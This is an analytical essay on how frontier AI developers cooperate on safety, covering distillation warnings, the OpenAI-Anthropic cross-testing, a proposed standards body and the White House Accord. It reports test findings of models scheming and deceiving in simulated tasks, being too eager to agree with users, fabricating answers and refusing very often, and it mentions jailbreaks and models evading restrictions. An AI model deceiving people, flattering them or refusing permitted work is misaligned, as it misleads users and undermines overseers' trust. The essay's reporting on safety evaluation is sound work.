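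In February the forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. The current channel leaves out SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, as well as every developer outside the United States. It also can't reach the many smaller companies that build on open models, though an attack on one of those models may affect all of them.

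### When the rival is someone else

Forum members' clearest common interest is in stopping other companies from copying their models through distillation. They reportedly exchanged information about such copying in April 2026. Two months later, the forum's director told a congressional subcommittee that this copying was a security problem because distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He said foreign states could then use the copied capabilities against the United States, and if the copier released its model openly, criminals could use it without any safeguards.

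Members would have reason to cooperate even if none of this worried them, because a cheap copy takes customers from all of them. Protection against copying also depends on the least protected developer, since a copier that loses access to developer A's model can switch to developer B's if it is nearly as good. A therefore benefits directly when it warns B about a suspicious group of accounts. B needs only its own customer records to use the warning, and A reveals something about how it detects copying but nothing about how its model works.

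The exchange on copying shows that the forum's members can work together quickly against a common competitor, but it is little evidence of whether they would share something that would help one member compete with the others.

Cooperation against copying may also carry legal risk. Meserole asked for guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to tell each other, and added that it would be especially valuable for distillation. He didn't explain why, but one possible reason is that competitors who agree on which customers to refuse can face a claim that they organised a boycott, even if each had a good reason to refuse.

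### A small common fund

The forum's AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers. It began in 2023 with a little over $10 million from several of the companies and from philanthropic donors. Meserole told Congress that the forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations in the nearly three years since its founding.

If the six members had paid all of that in equal shares, each would have contributed about $1.7 million, or less than $600,000 a year. These companies spend billions of dollars on computing power, so contributions of this size don't show how much they would give up for common safety research if the sacrifice were large enough to notice. The models of joint research predict this kind of underfunding.

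Still, this money has certainly changed hands, and the fund avoids most of the obstacles to pooling. Researchers outside the companies do the work, so no member has to show a rival its code. Outsiders can read and criticise what the researchers publish, which they can't do with the forum's private warnings. But outside researchers usually lack access to developers' unreleased models and internal records, and money alone doesn't provide it.

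### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own models.

Each company gave the other access to its models over a network and relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. Testers could then see how the models themselves behaved without those safeguards blocking harmful answers. Neither company had to hand over parameters, and the technical requirements were modest because the tests only needed models that could hold a conversation and use simulated tools.

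OpenAI's tests covered four subjects:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models did well when a user tried to override the instructions of the company running the chatbot, slightly better than o3.
- **Jailbreaks.** The Claude models resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini did.
- **False statements.** The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. The two OpenAI reasoning models answered more often and also made more things up.
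- **Scheming.** In simulated tasks that gave models a chance to deceive people, o3 and Sonnet 4 generally had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. It also found that most models from both companies were sometimes too eager to agree with users.

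These results don't support a ranking of the two companies, because each had designed its tests around its own models and knew less about how to get the best out of the other's. The tests of false statements were also harder than ordinary use because the models couldn't look anything up. A refusal rate of 70% could mean that a model declines questions it would get wrong, or that it refuses too often to be useful, and the two companies might reasonably disagree about whether avoiding errors matters more than being useful.

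The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI is nevertheless the best documented between two frontier developers, because outsiders can read what each company found in the other's products. Anthropic's favourable findings about o3 are more convincing than the same findings from OpenAI would have been, because a company has a reason to make its competitor look bad.

The exercise took staff time and computing power from each company and exposed each to some public criticism. Sharing unreleased models would have been much riskier, since the tester would have learned what its competitor was about to sell. But testing released models prevents less harm, and the findings go out of date quickly. Both companies had already released newer models by the time the reports appeared, and all the models in the exercise are now several generations old. To protect the public from new models, the companies would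 have to repeat the tests before each major release. They could use secure enclaves to reveal less to each other.

### From one exchange to a permanent testing body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body for such tests. He had already discussed the plan with almost every major developer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman called it "thoughtful" and Musk thought it was a good place to start discussions.

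The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* gives the details. The body would work roughly like this:

1. It would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as a frontier model, and raise them as models improve. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.
2. Developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release.
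3. The body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as biology and hacking, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get round restrictions. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.
4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States.

A body like this would pool money, mostly from the industry, to pay for specialists and the computing power to run large tests. It would eventually write its own secret tests, which no developer could train on. Because every developer would face the same tests, the results would be easier to compare than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

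The tests would also check that models write in a form people can read. That requirement could ease the competitive pressure to give up readable reasoning.

The biggest drawback for a developer would probably be delay. A company that releases a major model every three months could lose a third of that time to a 30-day review, unless it finished other work in the meantime. The delay would be easier to accept if competitors had to wait too, so each company has a reason to want the rule to apply to all of them. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough, which is a much bigger request than joint testing.

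### What remained of the plan in September

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Hassabis had wanted the body to be under federal oversight, but by then a draft executive order had failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The three companies went ahead without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed sources. Their tentative name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

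Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, collects later reports on what the authority would do. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. If it does only that, the companies would be pooling written rules rather than the testers and computing power in the July plan. Rivals can share rules more easily than those resources, but rules alone wouldn't find a dangerous flaw.

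Both plans are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA has power over brokers because the law requires most of them to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The companies' version would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision. No one has said how it would punish a member that broke its rules, and a member could presumably leave.

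Without the government, the plan also has less influence over developers outside the United States. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that their only incentive to submit to American tests would be access to the American market. A private body can't deny anyone access to that market. China had already called for a global organisation open to all countries, so its developers may have even less reason to join one that three American competitors designed.

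Many other companies, including Meta and SpaceXAI, have had no known part in designing the body. Hassabis's July plan included board seats for independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, but it is unclear whether the later version does. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Those developers could answer the accusation more easily if they invited others before settling the rules, because companies invited later can only accept or refuse what the founders wrote.

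The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no reliable report of a launch by early December, so the authority has not yet given developers a test, standard or auditor to use.

### Four commitments at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four commitments:

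- Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the same controls.
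- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the text recommends what companies "should" do. But it ends by stating that the companies "are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company that fell short could cite the word "should" to answer critics who cited the commitment.

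A company can meet all four commitments alone, without giving its rivals a single test result, and the accord makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology. The commitments may still make developers safer, but they add less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to let in outside evaluators.

Audits could support pooling later, since a developer is more likely to share with a rival if a trusted outsider has confirmed that the rival is careful. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. If developers A and B pass audits by different auditors using different methods, A learns only that B satisfied its own auditor.

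The three main arrangements involve different groups of companies, with only three in all of them:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planning the Standards Authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
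| SpaceXAI | No | No | Yes |

Some of the companies that these arrangements leave out have signed a separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Its signatories include six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. They promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta hadn't signed when BetaKit reported this, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Cohere's signature suggests that Gomez objects less to common standards than to letting his largest competitors write them.

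### Do the promised meetings protect the companies?

The part of the accord closest to pooling is a promise that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, suggests in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that this promise could be the most important part of the document if it works as the antitrust waiver Amodei had asked for.

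The promise probably gives the companies some practical reassurance. Federal officials would find it awkward to prosecute them for attending meetings that the president had endorsed in writing. A court might also be more willing to believe that the meetings had a legitimate purpose.

The accord is much less likely to work as a waiver. It has no legal force, so it can't change the Sherman Act or stop the companies' subscribers from suing. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies weren't immune just because officials had known of their price-raising scheme and tacitly approved it. The AI companies would have a better defence if they discussed only how to test models, but they would have that defence without the accord. The administration doesn't seem to regard the accord as a waiver either, since it dismissed the companies' request for an exemption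 in October, after the president had signed.

The meetings could therefore help with joint testing standards, which were probably lawful anyway, but would do little for an agreement to slow down. Outsiders will also have difficulty seeing what the companies exchange at the meetings unless the companies publish minutes or the standards themselves.

### The deadlines of 3 December

Members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them. CNA quotes the White House's statement, which sets out the following timetable:

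| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check. In January anyone can ask each company whether it has an auditor, and a company that doesn't answer will stand out if the other five do. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, because a company that only aims to hold a meeting can miss the date without breaking its promise.

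The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably use, which is slightly odd. The companies may want the auditors' help in writing the standards. But an auditor is not in a strong position to object when its client pays the fee and decides what counts as passing.

According to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor, the controls are supposed to monitor models "around critical areas" that the companies and the government hadn't finished defining. If each company chooses its own areas, six favourable audits could cover six different sets of risks. A common definition would be a small thing to share, and it would let developers compare their results. Outsiders could make the same comparison only if the companies published the audits. Under the accord, auditors report their findings to each company's own board, and the December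 timetable doesn't include publication.
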